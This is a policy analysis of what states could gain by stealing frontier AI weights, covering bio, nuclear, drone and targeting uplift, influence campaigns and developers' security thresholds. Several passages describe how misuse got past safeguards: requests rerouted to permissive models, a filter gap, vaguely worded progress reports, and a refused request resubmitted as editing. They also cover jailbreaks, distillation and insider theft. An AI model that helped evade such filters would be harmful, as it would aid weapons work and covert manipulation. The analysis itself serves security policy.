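Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class specialists, because the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. But Anthropic thought it could probably speed up a well-resourced team developing a new biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". The company also conceded that a determined state would have a significant chance of getting these abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were making this a priority.

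MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* (2026) notes that the judgement on Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. These tests are expensive, which helps to explain why the groups are so small. Anthropic also could not check whether the biological designs would work, so a plan that impressed the graders might still fail in a laboratory. Even if the designs would work, the trials do not show how much a state would gain by stealing the model. Measuring that would require experts to do the same task with the best open-weight model, and no public trial appears to have made this comparison.

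### State scientists already rent models

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Most worked on state-supported projects. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm, but said all the research could also have helped someone make a weapon.

One group wanted to give the chikungunya virus new properties at a military research institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, so the platform that had supplied access to Anthropic's models began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals, but the filters kept that researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help. In a third case, the filters did not treat a poxvirus research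 project as forbidden, so Opus 5 drafted its entire grant application in about an hour.

A state can already get a lot of help with biology by paying for access to AI models. A stolen copy of Mythos 5, the strongest model, would also help with the work that filters block, and nobody outside the state would see the questions. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of toxins vague in progress reports, which would be unnecessary with a private copy.

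Even with better engineering, the filters may miss some weapons research, because a company can't always infer what research is for from what a scientist asks, and the scientist may not know either. The Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive.

Other ways of obtaining dangerous capabilities may make stealing a model less valuable. Anthropic's research suggests that distillation can pass on dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology. A state may also be able to get unfiltered access without the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in the company's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. An agency that recruited one of those contractors could have avoided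 the filters, though its questions would still have passed through Anthropic's servers.

### What holds programmes back

A model's value to a programme depends on what is holding the programme back.

| Limit | Mature programme | Small or stalled programme | No programme | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment | Has them | Has some | Must buy or build them | Find suppliers and write orders, but not replace the goods |
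| Testing | Has sites, instruments and old results | Can afford few tests, which outsiders may notice | Has no test sites | Simulate some tests and help to explain failures |
| Hands-on skill | Has experienced teams | Depends on a few people | Has to train or hire people | Coach them, with disputed success |
| Knowledge | Has experts and secret records | Has gaps in some fields | Starts from published work | Fill many gaps, but rarely go beyond published work |

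A mature programme would mainly gain speed. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years, two for desk work and eight for building and testing. If a stolen model made the desk work ten times as fast, the project would take 8.2 years. If the state's best alternative model made it five times as fast, the project would take 8.4 years without the theft, so stealing the model would save only about ten weeks. If the stolen model also led to better designs that cut building and testing by a quarter, it would save another two years. But choosing better designs takes originality and strategic judgement, the two abilities that Anthropic's testers found weakest.

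A weapons programme may have a laboratory, materials and ten good scientists, but be stalled by one problem that none of them understands. A stolen model that solved it could save the programme years, if no free model could do the same. The closest public parallel is the rice exercise, in which generalists used a model to do work that would normally need a specialist.

A state with no weapons programme has the most to learn from a stolen model, but it would need years to build facilities and train people. By then, free models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. The state might still use the stolen model to plan its programme, but it would gain little by stealing the weights before it had facilities to use them in.

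Experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for it as a barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can learn more than experts might expect, but making one bomb is much less demanding than producing a reliable biological weapon for an army. If Brent and McKelvey are right, a model would help novices and new programmes more than the trials suggest. It would make less difference to a mature programme, which already has the skill.

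An AI model could help a state more with biological weapons than with chemical weapons. Many industrial countries could make known chemical agents without AI, and making enough for an army depends on factories and supplies. The materials for biological weapons occur in nature and can multiply, so more of the difficulty is in knowledge and skill.

Measuring how much AI speeds up a whole programme is harder still. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists weapons development among the fields that AI might automate, but for now the company tests only for the automation of AI research. With Mythos 5, the company saw no lasting doubling of its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A weapons programme would probably speed up less, because physical tests take longer than computer experiments.

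### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a model can't supply either. International controls rightly concentrate on these materials. The United States built its first bombs in 1945, before modern computers existed, so a lack of advanced AI isn't what stops most countries from building nuclear weapons. To produce the material, they would need large plants that are expensive, hard to hide and easy to attack.

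A model could still help a state that has started to build such plants by writing control software, helping to diagnose faults and helping to buy equipment secretly. Anthropic's September report describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to obtain restricted goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. Those goods were not for a nuclear programme, but a nuclear programme also needs many controlled parts. However, finding middlemen and writing emails does not require a frontier model, so one that anyone can download would probably do almost as well.

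A country with an established arsenal has secret data from past weapons tests. Its scientists could train a copy of a stolen model on that data inside a classified network to help maintain or redesign weapons, but they could do the same with an open-weight model.

There is much less public evidence about whether AI models can help build nuclear weapons than about whether they can help build biological ones, probably because governments keep the relevant nuclear knowledge secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the company's work to prevent nuclear misuse of its models with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads. Someone who stole a model could get around such safeguards.

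The greatest danger probably comes from a nuclear programme that already has plants and material but is stuck on a particular engineering problem. Most nuclear projects last far longer than a stolen model's lead over other models, but a solution found during that lead stays useful afterwards, as it does in codebreaking.

### Missiles and drones

States use conventional weapons far more often than nuclear, chemical or biological ones. Conventional weapons also rely more on software, especially to guide missiles and drones to their targets. A model's help with conventional weapons is therefore more likely to result in damage than its help with the other kinds.

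Anthropic's report describes a group in northern Yemen that had weapons hardware and used Claude in place of software engineers. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third checking the code. It was working on a guided rocket and hoped to build a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. A field test of the rocket appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

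This group resembles a small state programme. It could build and launch things but was short of skilled programmers, a gap that current models are good at filling. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, so a stolen copy would have saved it time. A good open-weight model might have done so too.

Another user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese research institutions including the military's Academy of Military Sciences, built about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. At one point, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The user had a model running on an internal network but also used Claude, despite the risk of exposure. This suggests that the internal model could not do everything the user needed, and that a stolen model might have been useful.

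Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares closed models with Kimi K3, the open-weight model from July. In the drone tests, each model wrote software for a small simulated drone and revised it after receiving the results of each flight, with a limit of 12 or 15 flights. In the location tests, models had to work out where someone took a photograph or where the writer of a set of posts lived.

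| Test | Opus 5 (closed) | Mythos 5 (closed) | Kimi K3 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 53% | 15% |
| Hits on a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 17% | 1.6% |
| Payload drops within 5 metres of a slowly moving target | 76% | 69% | 53% |
| The same with a weaving target and gusting wind | 28% | 7% | Almost none |
| Median error in locating a photograph | 181 km | 47 km | 385 km |
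| Median error in locating the author of posts | 21.7 km | 20.9 km | 26.4 km |

The gap is large for hitting moving vehicles and small for locating people from what they write. The most useful model to steal also depends on the job. Opus 5 was best at the drone tasks, but Mythos 5 was much better at working out where photographs were taken.

The hit rates are rough because each model had only five trials per setting in the vehicle tests. Flights in the same trial also used related versions of the same code, so one bad design could spoil many attempts. All the models failed almost completely against camouflaged or evasive vehicles. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones.

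Working alone also puts weak models at a disadvantage they would not have in a state laboratory, where human engineers could correct many of Kimi K3's mistakes. Some real drones have a separate device that tracks the target. Russia and Ukraine also have years of combat footage and can test new software at the front. For states like these, a stolen model's uplift is probably much smaller than the difference between 47 and 1.6 per cent suggests. Moonshot has also released a stronger model since the tests.

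Renting AI models is becoming less useful for weapons development because Anthropic has introduced new filters for such work. This may push states towards open-weight models or theft.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The best-known example of AI in large-scale targeting is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence data and helps officers identify and choose targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

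That is about one target every 86 seconds. Spending ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 21 officers. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. A large military could do that much checking if it wanted to, so AI does not by itself force officers to approve strikes without checking them properly.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation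 based on accounts from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials blamed the flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

Maven's role in the mistake is disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the system had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both accounts could be true, because an officer can approve a recommendation without checking it carefully. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

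Even less is known about Claude's role in the Minab strike. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but that does not establish whether Claude was used on the Minab target, or how. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The strike therefore cannot be used to judge how well Claude chooses targets.

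To build a targeting system like Maven, a rival that stole Claude's weights would still need satellites, drones, intercepted messages, secure networks and software to connect them. It would also need enough missiles to hit the targets it found. The Chinese military has many of these, and Chinese models to use with them. A stolen model might find more connections in the same data, but it would make much less difference than the whole targeting system does.

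A state could probably get most of the gain in speed without stealing a model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a 37,000-word set of social media posts that a person would need two and a half hours just to read. Kimi K3 was about as good as the leading closed models at linking accounts in the easy and medium cases, but worse when people hid their identities carefully, so a stolen model would be most useful against those people.

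A better model might also make fewer mistakes. If someone had given it recent images of Minab and asked it to check the old record, it might have detected the school. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). For a state that wants to hit military targets, fewer mistakes would make attacks more effective and could also spare civilians, so a better model could either increase or reduce total harm.

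A weaker military may gain more from a stolen model because it has fewer analysts and sensors of its own. Anthropic found a user linked to Iran who had Claude compile targeting handbooks on American naval forces from public information, including ship transponders, photograph captions and websites that revealed ship movements. An open-weight model could probably have done the same work. Even with the handbooks, Iran would need a ship's position at the time of the attack and a weapon that could get past the ship's defences.

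## Influence campaigns

An influence campaign tries to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. States could already produce more propaganda than people wanted to read, so better writing from a stolen model helps them only if nothing else limits the campaign. Influence campaigns may still look like the easiest way to weaponize a stolen model, because they need no laboratory or missiles and much of the work is writing, which language models do well.

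### What the work consists of

Suppose a government wants voters in a neighbouring country to turn against a defence treaty. Its staff have to write posts and articles in the neighbour's language and run accounts that seem to belong to local people. They also have to choose which voters to target, get the material to them, and find out whether anyone changed their mind.

| Part | How AI helps | What a stronger model would add |
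|---|---|---|
| Writing and translating | Produces fluent text in many languages at almost no cost | Little, since free models already write well |
| Running false accounts | Posts, replies and keeps each invented person consistent | Longer conversations without mistakes |
| Choosing audiences | Sorts voter records and posts into groups | Better profiles of individuals, if the state has the data |
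| Getting seen | Tests headlines and times posts | Little, since followers, broadcasters and advertising money matter more |
| Measuring effect | Counts reactions and summarises comments | Better analysis, but no access to what people privately think |

Commercial operators already use rented models for most of this. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to run more than 100 false accounts and to make tactical decisions about how the accounts engaged with people. Anthropic thought the messages resembled a state's but could not confirm that a state was involved.

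In its September 2026 report, Anthropic linked a larger platform to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's builders used Claude to profile voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies from census data and millions of voter records, and to manage about a thousand fake accounts on X. The platform could also generate artificial views on request, and one client asked for a million on the prime minister's account.

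### State campaigns and their audiences

Investigators often grade campaigns from one to six on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. Category One campaigns stay on one platform and Category Two campaigns use several, but neither kind spreads beyond its own accounts. Category Three campaigns reach several communities on several platforms, and mainstream media carry material from Category Four campaigns.

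Most of the recent cases below come from Anthropic's report and three OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The last row comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The companies could not tie every operator to a government.

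| Campaign | Operator | Models | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians | Chinese law enforcement | DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines; ChatGPT to edit reports | Under 150 of 50,000 posts got more than 300 shares or comments |
| Posts against American data centres and tariffs | Two groups in China, one probably at a company working for provincial governments | ChatGPT | Category One |
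| "Fish Food", posts for the Rybar network | Probably Russian | ChatGPT | Top of Category Three |
| "No Bell", articles about African politics | Probably Russian | ChatGPT, with some images from Gemini | Low Category Four |
| International Burke Institute, a fake think tank | Very probably Russian | ChatGPT | Low Category Three |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | A coordinator for a group that Anthropic ties to Russian foreign intelligence | Claude | Category Four |
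| Fake video about a Texas Senate candidate | Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group | Unknown | More than 850,000 viewers in a day |

The Chinese police campaign shows how little a refusal can achieve. In October 2025 a user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same operation, already under way. Hardly anyone noticed the operation, even though the user wrote of 300 operators in one province alone. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and the most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108.

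Fish Food comes close to a natural experiment on what makes a post succeed. One prompt produced seven tweets, and six accounts each posted one of them. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both tweets at the same time, so the 2,600-fold difference in views came almost entirely from who posted them.

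In the Central African Republic, the operator gave scripts written by Claude to Radio Lengo Songo, which already had listeners. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up the station in 2017. Anthropic found that state media of this kind reached the largest real audiences in its cases, while most other content drew little or no response. For example, a network of about 70 fake news sites, run by a French advertising agency for paying customers, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and got almost no visible reaction.

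The Texas video did find a large audience without a broadcaster. It falsely accused the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, of misconduct, and X took a day to suspend the account that posted it. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, argues that AI now distributes propaganda as well as making it. If she is right, the problem is serious, but model theft hardly affects it, because anyone can plant a story on the web and check whether public chatbots repeat it.

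Other investigators also find that influence campaigns have mostly stayed the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concludes that influence operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used AI for research, writing and translation, but that none gained a breakthrough capability. Researchers quoted in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) saw Kremlin-backed groups reviving familiar tactics.

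These cases may make AI campaigns look weaker than they are. AI companies can see only what happens on their own services, and they sometimes stop a campaign before it has an audience, as Anthropic did with the French network.

Audience size is also the wrong measure when a state wants to silence particular people. The Chinese user said some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Operators said they had filed thousands of false complaints against the critic Hui Bo and created dozens of accounts imitating his. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his real account by November 2025.

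### Experiments on persuasion

Bengio and colleagues collected the main experiments on whether AI can change people's minds. The effects below are in percentage points, and are usually changes in how much people agree with a statement. The experiments measured effects differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

| What the AI tried to change | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of humans |
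|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, through a short conversation | 2,190 | 16.5 points less belief | Not tested |
| Agreement with political propaganda, through a text | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Views on policy, through a text | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Views on policy, through a conversation | 76,977 | 12 | Not tested |
| Answers to trivia questions, through a conversation | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
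| Opinions of people writing posts with slanted AI suggestions | 1,506 | 13 | Not tested |

The propaganda experiment is the closest to what states do, because the human texts came from real covert campaigns. AI did slightly worse than the propagandists, so a state that already employs good writers would gain by producing more propaganda at lower cost. The conspiracy experiment is the most impressive, since people cared about those beliefs and the change lasted at least two months. But the AI was arguing for the truth, and researchers do not yet know whether models are as good at spreading false beliefs as true ones. The trivia experiment included deception, but few people are attached to their answers to trivia questions.

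The same message would probably have a much smaller effect outside the laboratory. All these participants had agreed to take part and paid attention, whereas a voter scrolling through a phone may ignore the message, hear the opposite from a friend, or have more to lose by being wrong.

The largest experiment, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), compared 17 models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.8 points more persuasive. If a state stole a model trained with ten times as much computing power as the best one it could download, the average effect on the policy questions would rise from 12 points to 13.8, or by 15 per cent. The state could get the same total change in opinion by reaching 15 per cent more people with the downloadable model. If the campaign reached 5 per cent of voters, the theft would add 0.09 points (0.05 × 1.8) to the average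 change in opinion across the electorate, which could decide only an extremely close vote.

Training and prompting can also make a model more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues report that training a model on whether people were convinced increases the effect further. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it this way, including someone who downloaded them. Tailoring messages to each person added about three points in some studies and almost nothing in others, and it depends more on personal data than on the model. A state with an open-weight model and records of its past campaigns might therefore persuade people better than one that had just stolen a stronger model but had no such records.

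The 17 models predate the best models of 2026, however, and the experiments tested short exchanges. Skills that matter over months, such as remembering a person's worries and staying in character, may improve by more than 1.8 points for each tenfold increase.

### The case that theft adds little

States run influence campaigns all the time, so a state that stole a model would almost certainly use it for one. It is less clear how much the model would help. Chinese police already run DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. A stolen model would give them somewhat better text, but few people see the text they already produce. Russia reaches its widest audiences through radio stations, news agencies and popular accounts that it would have with or without the theft.

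The two Chinese groups that ran campaigns against American data centres and tariffs are some evidence against this argument, because they used ChatGPT even though they could have used Chinese models and had to hide their location to get access. OpenAI does not know why they chose it. They may have preferred its English or its cartoons, or just used it out of habit. Using ChatGPT did not win either group an audience.

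The safeguards on rented models do stop some misuse. Claude refused to help the operator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed would probably have written the original version, so even in this case stealing a model would offer little advantage over downloading one.

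### Private conversations with millions of people

The argument for a large uplift is based on a different kind of campaign. A state could use AI to give each target a friendly correspondent that writes every day, remembers every conversation and slowly steers the target toward politics, instead of posting to crowds. Bengio and colleagues find that people are more easily persuaded when they interact with an AI for longer and in more personal ways. Human staff could not do this for a whole country. If each of the 300 operators in that Chinese province kept up 20 such friendships, they would reach only 6,000 people.

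A model could reach far more people. The figures below use the earlier assumptions that one copy of a model runs on 32 chips and writes 5,000 tokens per second. They also assume that each person gets 1,000 tokens a day, or roughly 750 words.

| | One million people | Twenty million people |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| Average speed needed | 11,600 tokens per second | 231,000 tokens per second |
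| Copies of the model | 3 | 47 |
| Chips | 96 | 1,504 |
| Cost at $40,000 per chip | $3.8 million | $60 million |
| False accounts, at 50 people each | 20,000 | 400,000 |

The real cost could be several times higher, because people chat mostly in the evening and the model has to reprocess long conversations. Many states could still afford it. The accounts would be harder to get. The platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts in the Takaichi operation within days, and this campaign would need a hundred times as many to reach a million people. Social media companies can notice thousands of accounts behaving alike even when no AI company can see what produces their messages.

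A state could also influence people through a popular app instead of false accounts. Tens of millions of people already use AI companions, and a government that controlled one could adjust what it told its users. But using a stolen model this way would be risky, because millions of people would be talking to it and its original developer might recognise it.

The wish to hide an influence campaign from AI companies gives a state little reason to steal a model, because a downloaded model is just as private. Theft matters here only if the stolen model is much better at long conversations, which it might be. A weaker model that contradicts itself in the third week could lose a friendship that a stronger one would have kept, and such small differences add up over months. Nobody has published a test of whether stronger models have this advantage.

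The gain from a stronger model is most plausible when the targets are few and wary. Anthropic found an operator who had cloned a real activist's account and was using it to talk live with his contacts inside Iran. The contacts knew the activist, so one wrong phrase could have exposed the operator. They also already trusted the account, so the operator didn't need to find an audience. A stronger model could help keep up the deception. It could also help choose targets, since closed models were better than Kimi K3 at linking carefully disguised accounts. The dissidents targeted could go to prison, a harm that counts of views or shares don't measure.

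American agencies could run such campaigns against China too, and Chen Yixin's warning covered threats to political security as well as hacking.

### Evidence that would decide between them

A long experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to talk for several weeks with either the best closed model or the best open-weight one, both given the same instructions and persuasion training. Months later, they would measure people's beliefs and actions, such as whether they signed a petition. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point difference between the models, which would make it much smaller than the largest experiment so far.

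The experiment would have to use harmless topics, since researchers can't ethically deceive thousands of people about an election. It would also leave out a real campaign's hardest step, getting strangers to start talking. Only social media companies have good data on that. They could measure how many people reply to accounts they later identify as fake, how long those conversations last, and whether the conversations get longer when operators switch to a better model.

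If the closed model were only a point or two more persuasive after several weeks, and few strangers replied to it, there would be little reason to fear that a rival state would steal it for mass persuasion. A ten-point lead would give more reason for concern, especially if false accounts were already keeping real people talking for months. The risk to small groups of dissidents needs separate evidence, such as tests of how long each model can impersonate someone to volunteers who know that person well.

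## Which capabilities current policies protect against states

Leading AI developers publish policies that list capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model should get stronger protection. How well each threshold guards against weaponization depends on whether the developer counts a state's use of stolen weights as one of the harms, and on how much security the developer then asks for. On RAND's scale of security levels, defence against states begins at SL4.

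Anthropic and Google both recommend security against theft by states for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic also recommends it for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons, but does not promise to provide it. Neither company recommends it for a model's ability to help with hacking or influence campaigns.

### Why Anthropic first left states out

Anthropic's scale of protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), is separate from RAND's. The company introduced ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In its 2024 and 2025 policies, Anthropic aimed to protect such models against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out state programmes that specifically target the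 company, saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

This argument depends on how much a model adds to what a state can already do. It was reasonable for weapons work, where a model that mainly helps beginners adds little to a state programme. But the company's reasoning did not cover the state's hackers, who might find a model very useful even if the weapons laboratory has no use for it.

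In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold, CBRN-4, for models that would substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs", for instance by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. Of the company thresholds discussed here, this one came closest to the goal of keeping states from weaponizing stolen models, because it was about a state's own weapons programme. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 security for models that reached the threshold, but had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve.

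Six weeks later Anthropic again narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 covers. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for anyone who uses it, was more likely to cause that than theft, and few employees could steal the model.

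The explanation works for the goal of preventing non-state misuse but not for the goal of preventing weaponization by states, because an intelligence service needs only one copy of the model, not thousands of people with access. One compromised employee might be enough to get that copy.

The original reason for leaving states out was that they would gain little from a stolen model. That reason had become much weaker by August 2026, since Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team developing a new biological weapon. The company still left out state attackers with novel methods, saying that no frontier developer could yet stop them. The exclusion now seems to rest mainly on how hard it is to stop a state.

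### Novel weapons

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still listed as the latest on 2 December. The policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not commit to doing alone. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

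The threshold most relevant to a state weapons laboratory concerns novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it when a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level meant to stop most ordinary state operations, adjusted to the strongest plausible attackers. For itself, it commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which leaves out targeted state attacks, though it plans to apply them to more kinds of use. It also promises to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early.

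The new threshold also no longer mentions state programmes. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. Many state laboratories fit that description, but so might a rich terrorist organisation. The change matters because states and terrorist groups need different help. A model could replace a specialist whom a terrorist group could never recruit. A major power already employs such specialists, but a model could still speed up routine work throughout a large weapons programme. CBRN-4 covered that kind of help, and the new threshold doesn't clearly do so.

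This part of the policy no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons either. A separate threshold for automated research mentions weapons development and could still cover them, but Anthropic tests for that threshold only in AI research. Leaving out nuclear weapons is easier to defend than leaving out states, because the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material.

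Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a lower security level, SL2+, for CBRN weapons. SL2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Google reasons that the people the model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as an OC3 group, such as a cybercrime syndicate.

Google assumes that the main theft risk comes from the people who would gain most from the model. That is sensible when the likely thieves are amateurs. But the framework has no separate threshold for a model that helps a state's weapons scientists, even though there is some evidence that experts can get more out of a model than beginners. Google's reasoning also leaves out the possibility that a state steals the model and then loses it to someone else.

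The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At High, OpenAI requires its own list of security controls. At Critical, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. The Critical threshold covers what a state laboratory would most want from a stolen model, but it doesn't distinguish experts who work for states from other experts.

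### Hacking

Google is unusually direct in acknowledging that models able to greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but it recommends only SL2+ for them. It argues that defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences and society could adapt, so higher security "and the resulting costs to innovation, are likely not warranted".

This is a serious argument. Strong security is expensive, and a thief's advantage does not last long, since open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in hacking after four to seven months. If defenders could also use that time to fix most of the flaws a stolen model finds, SL4 might cost more than it is worth.

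Relying on adaptation has at least three problems, though. Organisations fix flaws much more slowly than AI can find them, as the evidence on patching shows. Google also describes adaptation as a response to the theft, but the victim may not know it happened. And some of the harm, such as the decryption of stored messages, cannot be undone.

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. This may be partly because its policy covers only catastrophic risks, which the company describes as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack on a country's electricity supply during a war might qualify, but years of spying on its ministries probably would not. Espionage is nonetheless a state's most likely use of a stolen model.

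Anthropic takes the danger seriously in other ways. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that hacking has no chapter in the company's August risk report but influenced more of the changes in it than any other subject. The company kept Mythos 5 off general release because of its offensive abilities, and later sold the same weights to the public as Fable 5, with more filters.

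Anthropic also tries to protect hacking skill from distillation. In the report, it counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more exchanges and uses them to improve another model at coding, hacking or biology. To make this harder, the company shortens and rewrites parts of the reasoning that customers can see. Models it trained on the altered text gained clearly less at coding and hacking, while the results for biology were mixed. This defence is meant partly to keep rivals from learning Fable 5's hacking skills from its answers, but no threshold in the policy calls for stronger security against a rival that steals the weights, which would give it those skills in full.

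OpenAI does have hacking thresholds. A model reaches High if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could use in practice. It reaches Critical if it can do similar things to many hardened systems without human help. These are roughly the abilities that would help a good intelligence service most. As with weapons, though, OpenAI does not tie its security controls to RAND's scale, so an outsider can't tell from the thresholds whether the controls should stop an OC4 operation.

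### Influence campaigns

Google is the only one of the three companies with a threshold for manipulation, and calls it exploratory. A model would reach it by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google recommends SL2+ here too, because the harm would build up slowly and societies can defend themselves against large-scale manipulation.

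OpenAI included persuasion among its tracked risks until 2025, when it decided to handle it through usage rules and investigations. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for persuasion. These choices fit the evidence fairly well, since most state influence campaigns lack an audience and a stolen model would not give them one. The harm to a few hundred dissidents could still be serious, but it would be far below the scale these thresholds are meant for.

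### AI research gets the most protection

Google recommends its strongest security for models that speed up AI research. It recommends SL3 for a model that has helped make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and SL4 for one that can do the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same total cost.

The higher threshold calls for SL4 because a thief with enough computing power could use a model at that level to quickly reach abilities far beyond those in Google's other thresholds. Google considers that this could be catastrophic without an effective defence. For the lower threshold, it argues that much of the acceleration would come from whole systems of models built into how a company works. The weights alone would therefore be worth less, which weakens the case for going above SL3.

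Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 here, and this time it mentions states explicitly. It wants developers to show that nobody, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic illustrates doubling by supposing that a normal year's progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power. At double speed, a year would bring two normal years' progress, equivalent to using 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

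These thresholds reflect the fear that a country could lose its lead if a rival stole a model, and that the rival could use the model to build weapons. Anthropic writes of threats to international security and rapid changes in the global balance of power. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

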